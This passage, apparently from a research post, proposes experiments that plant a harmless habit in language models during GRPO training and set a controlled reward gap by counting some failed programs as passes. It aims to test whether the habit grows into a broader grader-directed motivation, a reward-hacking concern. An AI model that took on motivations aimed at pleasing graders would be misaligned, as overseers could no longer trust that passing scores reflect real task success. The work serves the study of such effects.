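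Researchers also need runs that differ only in length. The tasks, graders and learning rate should stay the same, because a short run that gradually lowers its learning rate isn't equivalent to the first part of a longer run. Khatri and colleagues provide a good procedure for reward, which is to fit a curve to the first half of a run, predict the second half and then continue training to check. Nobody appears to have published the same test for a motivation. The test would need several repeats, because chance can decide which habit leads, and matching runs with shuffled rewards to show how much the habit grows without selection. Correctly predicting a run twice as long would still be weak evidence for a forecast at a hundred times the length.

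The most informative design would let experimenters set the reward gap. They could teach a model a harmless habit, such as restating the input format before writing code, and fine-tune copies to show it in 1% or 5% of rollouts. During training, they would count one in twenty failed programs with the habit as passes. At a pass rate of 80%, this produces a gap of 0.01. A fixed bonus of 0.01 would produce the same gap, but GRPO would magnify it whenever all the answers in a group were correct. To keep the gap constant as the model improved, the experimenters would count a larger share of failures as passes, such as one in ten at a pass rate of 90%. In another set of runs, they would keep the share at one in twenty and let the gap shrink.

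Comparing the two starting levels would help identify the growth law even if the step size is unknown. If the gap stays constant, the replicator law predicts that a habit starting at 1% should take about 1.6 times as long to reach half of rollouts as one starting at 5%. Under the plain-gradient law, it should take about 4.4 times as long. Copies trained with no forgiven failures would show how far the habit drifts by itself. The maze experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* ran for up to 20,000 updates on four consumer graphics cards, so runs of the necessary length are feasible for very small models. A larger language model would need much more compute, but only a model that already understands graders could show whether a planted habit grows into a broader motivation. Experimenters could check for that by applying Højmark and colleagues' test of changed beliefs about the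 grader at each checkpoint.
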